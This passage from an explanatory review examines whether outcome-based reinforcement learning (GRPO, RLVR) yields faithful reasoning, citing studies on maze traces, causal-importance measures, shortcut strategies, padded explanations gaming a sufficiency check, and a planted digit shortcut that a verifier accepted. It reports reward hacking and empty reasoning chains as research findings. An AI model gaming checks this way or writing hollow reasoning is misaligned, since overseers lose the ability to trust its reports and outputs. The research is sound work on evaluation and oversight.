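If the checker works as described, a valid trace always comes with a correct plan, because the plan has to match the legal path that the trace found. Valmeekam and colleagues describe trace validity as an unreliable predictor of a correct plan, but the prediction can then fail only when a correct plan follows an invalid trace. On loop-free mazes this was rare, happening in about 2% of all responses.

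Correct plans with invalid traces became more common on harder problems. In a separate experiment, a model learned from searches with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new problems in this range, 87.9% of its correct plans had valid traces, compared with 51.8% on problems that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Part of this fall comes from the strictness of the check, because one error invalidates the whole trace, as with exact sequence match. Each operation takes five tokens, so a trace of 4,250 tokens has 850 operations. A model that got each operation right 99.92% of the time, independently, would produce an entirely valid trace only about half the time.

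Strictness is less likely to explain what happened when Valmeekam and colleagues trained the models further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The table follows the model that had learned from correct traces on mazes with random walls, tested on mazes of the same type. The last column is the product of the other two scores.

| Training step | Right plans | Valid traces among those | Right plan and valid trace |
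|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.2% | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| 70 | 82.4% | 65.3% | 53.8% |
| 140 | 89.1% | 43.4% | 38.7% |

By the end of this training, the model found far more paths than before but gave fewer responses that were right throughout. At step 70, validity had already fallen, but right plans had increased enough that the combined share still rose. A researcher who stopped there and looked only at that share might have concluded that the search itself had improved. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, however, validity among right plans rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. These models are small and were tested on a single type of problem, although Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results when they trained an existing eight-billion-parameter model on the traces.

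### Whether the answer depends on the chain

A reasoning chain can be valid even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. A model could choose a schedule from the question alone, then write a correctly sorted list and a faultless explanation that had no effect on that choice. A program or a good judge would still approve the chain. The mazes show the reverse case, where the written steps are invalid but a model trained without any steps does much worse.

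Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, introduced two measures of a reasoning chain. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) tests whether the model's answer depends on the chain. Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether someone else could get the answer from the chain.

To compute CIR, they cut the chain after each token and make the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability it gives to its original answer after seeing the question and the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after the whole chain of $T$ tokens. Then

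$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T), \qquad \text{JS}(p, q) = h\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{h(p)+h(q)}{2},$$

where $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With logarithms to base 2 its maximum is 1.

Suppose the probability of the final answer jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at some point in the chain. If it jumps at the start, CIR is close to 0, because the rest of the chain doesn't change the probability. If it jumps halfway through, CIR is about 0.27, and if it jumps at the end, CIR is about 0.53.

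Poor reasoning can still get a high CIR. If a chain rambles and then states a lucky guess in its last line, the answer becomes likely only at the end, so CIR is high. Bachmann and colleagues treated almost the same pattern, a late spike in the chance of reaching the right answer, as a sign of guessing. A low CIR shows that the model could have reached its answer without most of the chain, but not that it would have ignored a different chain.

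For SR, Yu and colleagues first delete the answer wherever it appears in the chain. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows the chain to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. In the scheduling example, a chain that reads only "sort by finish time and pick greedily" would fail, because the model couldn't apply it without the times. A chain that lists the times and works through each decision should pass. SR can be 1 even if the answer is wrong or steps are missing. A chain could also pass by repeating the whole question, so when Yu and colleagues train models to score well on SR, they use a stricter version that removes such repetition.

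Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on each of 40 tasks, including sorting numbers, rotating matrices and solving small sudoku puzzles. The reward depended only on the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means cutting the chain short made little difference to the answer.

These counts show that outcome rewards don't reliably make models use their reasoning, but not that there is a general decline, since CIR didn't fall on about half of the tasks. On the hardest problems in MATH, training raised accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Across the 40 tasks, CIR and SR both rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

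A control experiment supports the view that some of the chains did not help the model answer. Yu and colleagues retrained the model on the same tasks but made it answer immediately, without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, this version scored 5.3 percentage points higher on average than the version with reasoning. On tasks where at least one of the measures had ended high, the version with reasoning scored 18 points higher.

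Some chains became obviously empty. On the number puzzle futoshiki, one trained model's entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions. On other tasks, such as rotating and cropping a matrix, the model wrote a general plan but no intermediate results. Yu and colleagues also took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and first trained the model on 64 worked examples from o3-mini, without the final answers. After the same reinforcement learning, CIR ended at around 0.4 instead of 0.05, and accuracy was also higher.

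### What would show that the sorted list is unused

Alam and Rastogi argue that the sorted list doesn't reliably drive the schedule, because correct schedules are common and correct lists are rare. Testing this causally would have to involve changing the list and checking how the schedule changes. Cutting the chain before and after the list, as in CIR, would be a useful first step. If the schedule is already as likely before the list as after it, the model doesn't need the list. But if the schedule is more likely after the list, that wouldn't prove that the list's order matters, because the maze models also did better after writing traces with irrelevant content.

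The content has to change while the length and format stay the same. For the five-activity example, a researcher could stop a response right after its sorted list, replace that list with one of the lists below and let the model continue.

| List in the chain | Schedule from the greedy rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 2, 4 | correct list for comparison |
| 5, 2, 1, 4, 3 | 5, 2, 4 | wrong order, same schedule |
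| 1, 5, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3 | wrong order, different schedule |

If the model follows the list, it should often write 1, 3 in the third version, while the second version should change its output little. If the model doesn't use the list, it should write 5, 2, 4 about equally often in all three versions. Each version needs many samples because the schedule varies between responses even with the same input. The second version matters because a drop in accuracy after any wrong list could just mean that unusual text makes the model less accurate.

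To claim that the list has no effect, a researcher would need a small difference with a narrow interval around it. A result that fails to reach statistical significance isn't enough. In the audit of CoT-Pass@k, it took 720 paired solutions to limit an effect to within 1.5 points, which gives an idea of the scale required. The researcher would also have to show that the test can detect dependence where it exists, for example by running it on a model trained to apply the greedy rule to whatever list it receives.

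A correct schedule after a bad list could also mean that the model found the error in the list and sorted the activities again. Researchers would have to check the continuations for this, or make the model give its schedule immediately after the list. Both versions are worth running, because forcing an early answer also removes any later steps that the model would normally use.

Even a clear negative result would apply only to the written list. The network could still compare finish times internally and choose the schedule from those comparisons. It would then be sorting, at least in part, without using the list it wrote.

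## Using the stricter scores as training rewards

It may be unnecessary to train on a score that detects faults answer accuracy misses, though this is an obvious next step. Wen and colleagues prove that rewarding right answers with GRPO also makes sound reasoning chains more likely, even though the reward program checks only the answers.

### The case for rewarding only the answer

The theorem assumes that sound chains lead to right answers more often than unsound ones, so $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$ in the notation used earlier for answer accuracy. It also assumes that each group of sampled responses is large and includes both right and wrong answers.

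Let $p$ be the share of sound chains. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the average reward in a large group is $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages are:

$$\text{sound: } \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

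If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the first is positive and the second is negative. GRPO makes responses with positive advantages more likely, so Wen and colleagues conclude that $p$ rises throughout training.

In the earlier example, 20% of chains were sound, with $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The average reward is 0.39 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Sound chains therefore get an average advantage of +1.15, and unsound chains get −0.29. If better shortcuts raise $\beta$ to 0.65, the average advantage of sound chains falls to +0.53.

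Wen and colleagues expect the opposite, with $\beta$ falling during training as the model relies less on spurious patterns, but the theorem doesn't establish this. In Helff and colleagues' controlled experiment, shortcuts became more common under an outcome-only check. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that base models often start far from the ideal of $\alpha$ near 1 and $\beta$ near 0, and may need fine-tuning before RLVR.

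### Effective shortcuts and missing chains

The theorem gives all unsound chains the same success rate, but in practice some unsound methods succeed much more often than others. Suppose a model produces three kinds of response to a problem.

| Kind of response | Share | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chain | 5% | 90% | +0.72 |
| Effective shortcut | 80% | 60% | +0.12 |
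| Other unsound chain | 15% | 10% | −0.88 |

The first assumption holds because $\alpha$ is 0.90 and $\beta$, averaged over both unsound kinds, is 0.52. But the shortcut also has a positive advantage because it is right more often than the average response.

The share of sound chains can even fall. Suppose the model has one adjustable number for each kind of response and turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax, as language models do for tokens. The expected update to each number is then proportional to the share of that kind times its advantage, which is +0.036 for sound chains, +0.096 for shortcuts and −0.132 for the remaining kind. A kind becomes more probable only if its number rises by more than the share-weighted average change of +0.059, so shortcuts gain probability and sound chains lose a little. The last step of the proof therefore doesn't hold in general when there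 are more than two kinds of response.

With enough noiseless updates, the sound chains in this example would come to dominate, because they reach the right answer most often. Actual training is shorter and depends on small samples. If 5% of chains are sound, about two thirds of groups of eight contain none.

The results on the increasing-subsequence problem went against the theorem's prediction. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only the numerical answer, the model soon stopped writing out its steps, so even its correct answers lacked a sound chain of reasoning.

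This doesn't refute the assumption that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, because a complete and correct calculation almost always ends with the right number. But the model probably wrote few such calculations. Most of the comparisons within each group would then have been between long, faulty attempts and short guesses, and the theorem doesn't predict which of these becomes more common. If the guesses were right more often, training would favour them. The few correct calculations could also disappear, because they begin much like the long, faulty ones. The scheduling results fit the theorem better, since rewarding the right number also improved the schedules.

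### Rewarding the sequence

Alam and Rastogi also trained models on two rewards for the listed sequence. The exact-sequence reward is simply the exact sequence match score. The prefix reward gives credit for a correct beginning:

$$r_{\text{prefix}} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{m}{L} - 0.1\,w\right\}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of correct items before the first mistake and $L$ is the length of the correct sequence. The penalty term $w$ is 1 if the list is missing or has the wrong length, and 0 otherwise.

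For the five-activity example, the correct schedule is 5, 2, 4. A response that lists 5, 2 gets an exact-sequence reward of 0. Its prefix reward is 2/3 for the two correct items, minus 0.1 for the wrong length, which gives 0.57. The table shows some other lists.

| List | Exact-sequence reward | Prefix reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 2, 4, 3 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5, 2 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 5, 1, 4 | 0 | 0.33 |
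| 2, 4 | 0 | 0 |

The prefix reward doesn't measure how usable a schedule is. The list 5, 2, 4, 3 gets 0.90 even though it double-books the room. The list 2, 4 has no overlaps and contains two of the three right activities, but it gets no reward because it doesn't start with 5.

Partial credit might still help training, because the exact-sequence reward gives no learning signal when every sequence in a group is wrong. This was probably common at first, since on most test instances the untrained model didn't find the correct schedule even once in 256 samples. The table compares majority-vote scores after training on each reward.

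| Reward | Scheduling: number | Scheduling: sequence | Subsequence: number | Subsequence: sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.58 | about 0.08 |
| Exact sequence | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Prefix | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Both sequence rewards roughly doubled the sequence score on scheduling and raised it about fivefold on increasing subsequences. The subsequence scores in the first row probably belong to the model trained on the number. The number scores also rose, even though neither reward depended on the number the model reported. A model that has found the right list can get the number by counting the items in it.

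The prefix reward was no better than the exact one at producing correct sequences, so the lack of partial credit wasn't a serious obstacle here. Training could start from the few instances the model could already solve some of the time, and what it learned carried over to lists of other lengths. On increasing subsequences, the prefix reward led to more correct numbers, perhaps because its penalty term depends directly on the length of the list. The two-point difference in sequence scores amounts to about nine test lists and could easily be noise.

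The gap between answer accuracy and sequence match nearly closed on scheduling, but on increasing subsequences it was still 21 points with the exact reward and 30 with the prefix reward. Answer accuracy alone would overstate the model's performance on that problem even after training on the sequence.

### Rewarding the sorted list

The schedules improved, but the scores for the sorted lists rose only slightly, so Alam and Rastogi tried using exact sorting as the reward.

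Used alone, this reward reduced the accuracy of both numbers and schedules to nearly zero. The model submitted the entire sorted list as its schedule and ignored the rule against overlaps. In the five-activity example, it would answer 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 instead of 5, 2, 4. The sorting reward did not reward the second half of the task or penalize putting the sorted list in the wrong place.

Alam and Rastogi then gave the number, the sequence and the sorted list equal weight in the reward. Scores for numbers and schedules recovered to about the level of the model trained on sequences, but sorting on the test problems didn't improve. They conclude that learning to sort in isolation doesn't help with scheduling.

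The combined run is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the model never learned to sort the test lists. One likely reason is that perfect sorts were too rare to reward. The untrained model produced a perfect sort 0.17% of the time on the test lists. At that rate, at most 1.4% of groups of eight would contain one, so the sorting term would almost never affect training. The rate may have been higher on the training lists, which had different lengths. A reward based on Kendall's tau or the longest sorted subsequence would give better-sorted lists higher scores even if none was perfect, but Alam and Rastogi didn't try one.

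In a third experiment, the model received rewards only for sorting during the first 10, 20 or 30 of 120 updates, and only for the number after that. It recovered after 10 updates on sorting, but recovery was much harder after 20 or 30. After 30, its answers didn't improve even on the training problems.

GRPO's use of groups may explain this. If the model almost always submits the full list, nearly every group contains eight wrong numbers and produces no learning signal. If the chance of a right number has fallen to 0.1%, an update with 256 prompts would have only about two groups that include one. The order in which a model learns two skills can therefore matter, because training on the first may remove the varied responses that training on the second needs.

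### Laboratory protocols, where order is one term among several

Rewarding order worked better in a study of laboratory protocols, the written instructions for experiments. In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model called Thoth to write protocols. Thoth first outlines each step as an action, the objects it applies to and settings such as temperature, then writes the step out in full.

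The reward includes a strict order score, which is 1 if the listed actions match the reference sequence exactly or if removing steps from one sequence gives the other, and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues also define a graded order score, which is the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the length of the reference. Their example is a four-step protocol: harvest, lyse (break open the cells), centrifuge and quantify.

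| Listed actions | Strict order | Graded order |
|---|---|---|
| harvest, lyse, quantify | 1 | 0.75 |
| harvest, centrifuge, lyse, quantify | 0 | 0.75 |
| lyse, harvest, quantify, centrifuge | 0 | 0.50 |

The graded score is the same for a missing step and a swapped pair, but the strict score accepts the omission and rejects the swap. The strict score would also give full marks to a protocol containing only "harvest", so a model could easily exploit it if it were the only reward.

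Other terms in the reward prevent this. Sun and colleagues add the order score to a score for matching objects and settings, then multiply the sum by a score for the number of steps. When the reference has four steps, the multiplier is 1 for a protocol with four steps, 0.71 for three or five, and 0 if the count is off by two or more, so the one-step protocol gets no reward. A protocol also gets no reward if its outline and full text don't match.

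They tested each part of the reward by removing or replacing it in a separate training run. "Exact order" below is the share of protocols whose sequence of actions matches the reference exactly. The graded score here divides by the average length of the two sequences, so extra steps lower it.

| Reward | Exact order | Graded order | Right number of steps | Word overlap (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
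| Full reward | 25.5% | 75.3 | 53.0% | 43.6 |
| Without the order term | 12.8% | 61.3 | 33.3% | 37.3 |
| Without the step-count term | 6.8% | 56.0 | 10.0% | 43.1 |
| Graded order instead of strict | 20.8% | 71.8 | 35.3% | 39.9 |
| Text similarity only | 21.5% | 63.4 | 44.5% | 45.5 |

Removing the order term halved the exact-order score, but removing the step-count term reduced it even more. Order and completeness depended on each other in training, as they do in evaluation.

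Training on strict order also produced a higher graded score than training on graded order. The same was true in three other comparisons that combined the terms differently. The graded reward divides only by the length of the reference, so extra steps can't lower that term and may add a match. This could explain why fewer of the protocols produced after graded training had the right number of steps. Together with the results for the prefix reward, this suggests that partial credit isn't always a better training signal, even if it is more informative as a measurement.

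The text-similarity reward led to the highest word overlap in the table but clearly worse order than the full reward. Each reward mainly improved the scores closest to it, which complicates the comparison with other models. Thoth beat ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on all five measures the study used to judge whether a protocol could be carried out, but those measures come from the same scoring scheme as Thoth's reward, and the other models hadn't trained on it. Thoth's higher word overlap is more independent evidence, though it still measures similarity to a reference. Carrying out the protocols in a laboratory would be a much better test.

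These results differ from those of the sorting reward for at least two reasons. Sun and colleagues rewarded the order of the final output, whereas Alam and Rastogi rewarded an intermediate list that was not itself an answer. Thoth had also trained on protocols before the reinforcement learning began, so it probably produced enough good responses to reward.

### Partial checks of an explanation

Researchers usually cannot know exactly how far a reward differs from the real goal. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where they could calculate the difference for every response. A set of rules determines whether to allow or block a software agent's action, based on ten features such as the tool used and the level of authorisation. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it.

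There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can find every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the values of the others, but stops guaranteeing it if any feature is removed from the set. The exact score is the F1 of precision (the share of cited features that belong to such a reason) and recall (the share of that reason's features that the response cites), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

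The researchers compared this exact score with checks that require less computation. An outcome-only check tests whether the response names the right decision. A sufficiency check tests how far the cited features guarantee that decision, and a recall-only check tests whether any needed features are missing.

Before training, they measured each check's selection error, which is how often it preferred the worse of two explanations with different exact scores, counting a tie as half an error. The outcome-only check had a selection error of 0.504, no better than a coin toss, because faithful and unfaithful explanations usually named the same decision.

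They then trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each check as the reward. The model's exact score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

| Reward | Selection error | Exact score after training | Steps with no learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Outcome only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
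| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |

The model trained on outcomes quickly named the right decision in nearly every response. The responses in most groups then received identical rewards, so training stopped having any effect, and the explanations stayed about as good as before.

The sufficiency check did more harm because the model learned to pad its explanations with extra features, which can never make a set less sufficient. In one late example, it cited eight features when three determined the decision. If those three are the only minimal reason, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.55, but the explanation still gets full marks on the sufficiency check. In the first run, the sufficiency score on test problems reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. The recall-only reward led to the same padding.

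The outcome-only check had the highest selection error but did less harm than the sufficiency check, so selection error alone doesn't predict the damage. The damage also depends on whether the model keeps getting a learning signal and whether the check's scores are too high or too low. Arunkumar and colleagues found that checks with inflated scores did more damage for a given amount of misranking.

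They repeated the experiment with different software, another model and other settings. Training on sufficiency produced worse explanations than training on the exact score in all ten comparisons, and the difference was clear in seven. The loss was smaller than in the original runs, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218, and they couldn't explain why, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. All the models were small, and the task was always to explain an access decision.

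In a single run, training on scores from an imperfect check led to an exact score of 0.865, about the same as training on the exact score itself. For this check, a Claude Haiku judge listed the features each explanation cited, and a program scored that list. The judge's task was much easier than finding errors in a mathematical argument, which the judges tested by Taşaltı and colleagues did badly. Still, the result suggests that a judge can be a useful source of reward when its task is narrow and someone has measured its errors beforehand.

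### When reward rises and correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when training on an imperfect check makes a model worse. They assume the check accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let $a$ be the share of responses it accepts and $e$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The average reward is $a$, while the share of correct responses is $a(1-e)$.

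Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the error share among accepted responses rises from 20% to 40%. The reward has gone up by ten points, but the share of correct responses has fallen from 40% to 36%. If the error share had risen only to 30%, correct responses would have increased to 42%. With dots for rates of change, the reward rises while correctness falls when $\dot a > 0$ and

$$a\,\dot e > (1-e)\,\dot a.$$

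The left side is the loss from accepted responses becoming less reliable, and the right side is the gain from more responses being accepted.

This applies directly to Wen and colleagues' theorem if "correct" means a right answer with a sound chain of reasoning and "accepted error" means a right answer without one. The reward can then rise while sound solutions become less common, as in the example with the effective shortcut.

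Moya and colleagues also derive when the error share grows. Let $g_C$, $g_E$ and $g_R$ be the directions in which changing the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. In an idealised version of training with continuous, noiseless updates, the error share grows if and only if

$$(g_E-g_C)\cdot(g_C-g_R) + e\,\lVert g_E-g_C\rVert^2 > 0.$$

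The first term is positive if favouring correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and it grows with the error share if the directions are held fixed, so training can make errors that are already common even more common.

In their simulations of a simple decision problem, the outcome depended on the share of accepted responses that were errors at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. An early rise in correctness therefore doesn't guarantee that an imperfect reward will stay harmless.

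They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The check read only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so a response that copied the hint passed. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had planted the shortcut and taught the model to use it beforehand, so the result shows how large the gap between accepted and correct responses can get but doesn't show how often such gaps occur in practice.

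The training records alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. Two tasks can have the same prompts and the same check, even though every accepted response is correct in one task and some are wrong in the other. The check gives the same rewards in both, so the training records are also the same. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only these records can tell the two tasks apart, however long training lasts. Someone who knows the digit rules could see the errors by reading a few responses, but would be using information that the check doesn't provide.

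They then added that information by auditing accepted responses for full correctness. Their method changes the training update to make audited errors less likely, and removes the part of that change that would slow the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited about a quarter. The audits used a program that had the correct digits. Human or model auditors would make mistakes, which could weaken the correction.

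### Keeping one measure out of training

Once a model has been trained on a score, a high score is weaker evidence of anything beyond what the score directly measures. The model trained on exact sequences was correct by majority vote on 72% of scheduling instances, including lists of lengths it had never trained on. Because the reward checked the schedule exactly, this is good evidence that the model can find correct schedules. It is weak evidence that the model does so by sorting and picking greedily, since any method that produced the right list would have earned the same reward.

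An independent measure has to test something the reward doesn't. New problems scored by the same program aren't enough, because a shortcut can work on those too. In the digit task, the check accepted nearly every response to new prompts, and only a comparison of all the digits revealed the errors. For the model trained on the number of activities, the schedule and the sorted list could serve as independent measures. After training on the schedule, only the sorted list could. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded all three, none of these scores was independent, so they would have needed another test, such as replacing the sorted list partway through a response to see whether the schedule changed.

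The held-out measure must also be detailed enough to show the likely fault. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padded model on real access policies, where it had the highest F1 of the models they compared, 0.779. Its recall was 0.965 because it cited nearly every feature, and its precision was tied for the lowest at 0.702. F1 alone would have made it look like the best model, although it still had the habit it learned from the faulty reward.

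A measure can also lose its independence without being part of the reward. If researchers train ten models and keep the one with the best sorting score, some of that model's lead may come from luck or from a shortcut that works on the sorting check. Audits used to correct training have the same problem, so researchers need a separate set of audited responses for the final evaluation.
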